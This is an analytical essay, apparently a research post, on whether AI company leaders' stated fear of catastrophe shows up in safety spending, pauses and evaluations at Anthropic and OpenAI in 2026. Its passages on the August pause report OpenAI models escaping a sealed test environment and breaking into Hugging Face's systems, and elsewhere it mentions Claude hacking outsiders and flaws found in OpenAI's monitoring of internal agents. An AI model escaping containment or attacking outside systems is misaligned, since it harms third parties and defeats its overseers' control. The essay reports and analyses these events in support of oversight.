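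That standard is less demanding than it may sound, because a researcher can measure scale by compute, growth, staff or revenue and needs only one of them to fit. With three unrelated measures, the chance that at least one comes that close is about 12%. The rankings are also uncertain. Epoch AI's intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely, and Anthropic and Meta could plausibly swap ranks.

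A bigger problem is that the table includes only people who chose to build. Suppose twenty people could each start an AI company, and ten of them are worried about catastrophe. Eight of the worried people refuse to build, and the other two create companies of 300 units each. Six of the unworried people create companies of 150 units each. Among the resulting companies, those with worried founders are twice as large. But averaged over all ten people in each group, the worried build 60 units each and the unworried build 90. Even a perfect match in the table would therefore leave open whether fear makes people build more or less, because nobody keeps a list of the people who thought about starting a frontier company and were too frightened to do it.

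### What would allow a better test

More companies would help, but there aren't enough. Detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 reliably takes about 30 independent cases, and even with the leading Chinese developers and SSI the total falls far short. Following the same companies over time is more promising. It would need:

- safety's share of research compute and research staff at each developer, every quarter, under one definition that outsiders check;
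- compute for research reported separately from compute for customers;
- each leader's estimate for the same event by the same date, collected privately and before any fundraising;
- a record of when a leader was replaced or had a clear change of mind, so that researchers can see whether share or scale moved afterwards;
- some account of capable founders and researchers who stayed out because of the risk.

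A comparison could usefully start with Amodei's change of mind in September 2026. Anthropic expects coordinated pacing to shift its figures anyway, so a rise in its safety share would be weak evidence about belief under an industry agreement and stronger evidence without one.

Anthropic could also answer much of the question about itself without waiting for anyone else. If it has kept its computing records, it could apply the July 2026 definition to one week from each earlier year and publish the results.

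## What leaders do with a place at the frontier

The argument for having a careful developer at the frontier depends on that developer at some point giving up speed for safety when a careless one wouldn't. Figures for staff and compute can miss such choices, so conduct is worth examining separately.

A step that delays a company's work or reduces its revenue is stronger evidence than one that does neither, which an unworried company might take for publicity. A condition fixed in advance, such as a test result that triggers a pause, is stronger evidence than a decision made at the time, because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to continue. Moving people or chips from capability work to safety work directly raises safety's share of effort. All of these steps need outside verification, since a company that announces a delayed training run may not have been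 ready to start it. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 clearly meets all four standards, though several steps meet one or two.

### From holding back to leading

Anthropic first showed restraint in 2022, when it delayed the release of its first Claude model. The delay probably hurt the company commercially, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. No published rule required the delay. Anthropic had wanted to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once the race had begun.

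By 2026 Anthropic was at the front. After the White House accord with AI companies in September, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei agreed in October that the company could have handled this better. The remark goes further than his own view that the race to the top also works for companies that aren't leading. A company that thought safety was impossible from second place could never accept a delay that would make it lose first place, however dangerous its next model looked.

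### The responsible scaling policy

In its responsible scaling policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or holding back deployment if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. The commitment didn't depend on what rivals were doing, which made it the clearest example of a condition fixed in advance.

According to Calvin's list, the third version, from 2026, abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. If Anthropic has a lead, it is still supposed to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead.

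This promise never requires a company to give up more time than its lead, and it requires nothing of a company in second place. Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the commitment is small even if Anthropic honors it fully. It also gives a worried leader a safety reason to want a longer lead, and therefore more compute.

The revision may be sincere. In most of the race models, a leader that stops alone while determined rivals continue gives up its position and removes only part of the danger. Someone who believed those models might well prefer a promise that applies only while the company is ahead. But outsiders can no longer predict from the policy what Anthropic will do, because the company has to judge whether it is ahead, by how much, and whether its own argument about risk is strong.

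Calvin also complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", that contains nothing binding about how it uses models internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has some grounds for this, having seen rigid rules waste effort. But a company fixes conditions in advance to limit its own flexibility, so he concedes much of the complaint by defending the changes this way.

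### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's leaders talk about catastrophe less than Amodei does, yet OpenAI paused some of its training before Anthropic did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

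Two events led to this. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then on August 7, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave such strong results that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk. OpenAI had defined that level in its preparedness framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. So a condition set in advance contributed to the pause, although it is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have paused without the break-in.

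OpenAI also began running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so the effect on safety's share of total compute depends on how much work is monitored. Suppose OpenAI gives safety 5% of its research compute and monitoring covers a quarter of the research. Monitoring then adds 5 units to every 100, and safety's share rises to about 9.5% if monitoring counts as safety work. If monitoring covered all the research, the share would be about 21%.

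Monitoring can also slow capability work a little. If OpenAI has to take the chips for monitoring from the work being monitored, that work loses about 17% of its compute. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, it would then advance about 9% more slowly.

OpenAI announced all of this itself, and outsiders have checked only part of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks with Redwood Research examining how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions, among its related reports, that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it was up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

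Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, and it carried on. Its leader was more openly afraid than the leader of the company that paused, which had just had a serious incident. This is only one comparison, but in that month a recent accident predicted who would pause better than a leader's stated fear did.

### A resignation and a change of course

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out his argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he didn't claim it was fake. He thought researchers who clearly see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't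 be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

Hubinger and Coxon agree about most of the facts but disagree about what a person should do given those facts. Hubinger's answer doesn't refute Coxon's main charge, because a company can try its best at alignment and also race. His admission also makes the break-even test harder for Anthropic to pass. If the head of alignment science doesn't think the company is clearly on track for a solution, it would be rash to assume that a careful leader removes most of the risk.

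Within days, Amodei called for pacing, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He told every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic had judged its own incidents less severely. According to Calvin's list, it wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

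Without waiting for anyone else, Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. He wants them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access to what its internal risk teams can see. Amodei wrote that work with them had begun by late November.

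Embedding evaluators takes little time, though it could embarrass the company. Its value depends on whether evaluators can do anything when they find a problem. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can take away any authority over it held by METR, the evaluator Amodei names. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed connections that would probably require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

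### Two lists of Anthropic's conduct

Calvin's October list started with signs of growth. Besides the $500 billion of compute deals and Claude leading 26% of AI research work, it included a team to design Anthropic's own chips and heavy use of compute to speed up AI research.

Amodei answered with his own list of actions from the previous year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The company supported SB 53 when that was politically risky. It put strong filters on its models against biological weapons and delayed the release of Mythos, its model with advanced hacking skills. It also clashed with the Department of War, supported export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, and gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these actions far outweighed the items on Calvin's list, and said the signs of growth were ordinary business that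 predated his call for pacing.

Mowshowitz accepts that these actions came at substantial cost, though he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough, if the problem requires more than competence and care.

The two lists don't really conflict, because Calvin's opening items concern scale, while Amodei's mostly concern lost sales and political risk. A company can grow fast and also turn away customers. The delay to Mythos limited who could use the model, and nothing in Amodei's list shows that Anthropic did less capability research or gave safety a larger fraction of its effort. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will accept lost sales and political risk for some kinds of safety, but not that it will slow down.

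Steven Adler reports that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That view seems unfair given this record, but the most capable company is also the most likely to build the first model that nobody can control, even if it is more careful than the others.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed

About two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free.

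Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains some of this uncertainty. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look bigger than it was.

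METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. A developer can therefore double its pace without buying chips any faster than before, and measures of total scale based on compute won't capture the speedup.

To speed up AI progress, research labor has to speed up considerably more than the models do. Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to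 nine times. Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

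Anthropic's reason is plausible, since it has long kept capability research private to avoid speeding up the field. The secrecy also protects its commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for allowing the investigation at all and wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

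METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This omission matters more than the redactions for judging safety's share. The check would have been the first outside test of a number like Anthropic's 6%. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as a shortage of time, but it is still the only source for its safety share.

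The assessment also matters for the scaling policy, whose July 2026 version includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and METR calculated from one of its main indicators that the acceleration was 1.97.

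METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so a threshold of exactly 2 can't settle the matter by itself. The company therefore has to use its judgment, which a rule fixed in advance was supposed to avoid.

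Gyges was partly right about METR. METR couldn't make Anthropic finish the compute check or publish the evidence, and it noted that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. One team member had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. But METR told the public about the dropped check, the redactions and the job offer, and it disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. So an evaluator with little power over a company can still reveal a good deal, provided the company lets it say which information it had to leave out.

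### The steps of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence that he believes in the danger than OpenAI's pause, which followed a break-in. Lotz reports that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

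Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists security, monitoring and safeguards among their new areas of work.

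A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but could be a much larger part of its research staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company had 1,500 researchers and 10% of them worked on safety. Moving 100 more to safety would raise its share of researchers to about 17%. Nobody can work out the true change unless Anthropic publishes the real numbers and how long the transfers will last. Still, moving staff from capability work to safety work raises safety's share by any reasonable definition, and no other step that month raised it as directly.

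Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Dean and Larsen think their compute disclosures could help outsiders verify such waits.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The pause could cost revenue. It protects the public from misuse of those models, but Anthropic's own researchers can still use them, so it can widen the gap between the models the company has and the ones outsiders know about. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing agreements fail when companies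 keep internal models secret for a long time, which is another reason to want evaluators inside the company.

Anthropic announced the six-week delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The new money made the delay easier to afford than it would have been for a company about to run out, but Anthropic now had public shareholders who could sell if they disliked the decision.

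Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious and somebody would blow the whistle. The evaluators inside Anthropic could answer this better by checking when the company had originally scheduled the run and what it used the chips for instead.

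Whether the delay raised safety's share also depends on how Anthropic used the freed chips. Suppose the run would have taken 20% of Anthropic's research compute, and safety was getting 6%. If all the freed compute went to safety, safety's share would rise to 26% for those weeks. If it went to serving customers, safety would have 7.5% of the remaining research compute. If it went to smaller capability experiments, safety's share would stay at 6%. Anthropic has said that smaller-scale research continues, so some of the compute probably went to experiments.

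### How much time the steps buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading companies are so close. The AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low because of the model behind it.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep finding better algorithms during the six weeks, and a run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Amodei may still be right about the commercial cost. The next product could easily arrive six weeks late, and customers could switch to a rival in the meantime, while AI reaches later milestones almost on schedule. In that case Anthropic would have lost business and gained very little extra time, apart from whatever it gained in security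 and alignment.

The 14-day wait looks smaller but would delay progress more, because it applies each time one model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. By these estimates, the delay grows almost in proportion to the wait, so Anthropic's experiment would achieve a fraction of the delay that Amodei's recommendation to lawmakers would. Lifland supports the idea but wants an even longer wait.

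These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they depend on Anthropic treating small updates as models that advance the frontier. Otherwise, a company could avoid most of the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

If each month of preparation cuts the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, a postponement of two to three days cuts it by about 0.03 to 0.04 points, and one of two to four weeks by about 0.2 to 0.4 points. These small gains assume that no rival reaches the same point first. The larger benefit may come from showing other companies that a waiting period is workable, as the race to the top predicts. That benefit depends on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI adopting one.

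### Which steps change share or scale

The table separates safety's share of effort from the speed of capability work and from total scale.

| Step | Safety share | Speed of capability work | Total scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy, third version | No change | Removes a brake that would have worked without a lead | No change |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Up for two weeks, if the chips went to safety tests | Slower briefly in one kind of training | No change |
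| OpenAI's monitoring | Up, if monitoring counts as safety work | Slightly slower, if the chips come from the same work | No change |
| Embedded evaluators | No change | No change | No change |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | Up | Probably slower | No change |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Depends on where the chips went | Two to three days | No change |
| 14-day wait | No change | About two to four weeks, if kept up | No change |
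| Pause in general release | No change | Little direct effect | Could grow more slowly if revenue falls |

The evaluators have no direct effect, but they could matter a great deal because they could fill in the uncertain cells. They could also tell whether the staff transfers were permanent and whether Anthropic hired new capability researchers to replace the people it moved.

Only the release pause has an obvious way to limit total scale, and its effect is probably small because Anthropic has so much cash. None of the company's announced steps cancels any of its roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute. In its most careful period so far, Anthropic has changed what some of its staff work on and when it trains and uses its models, but it still plans to become much larger.
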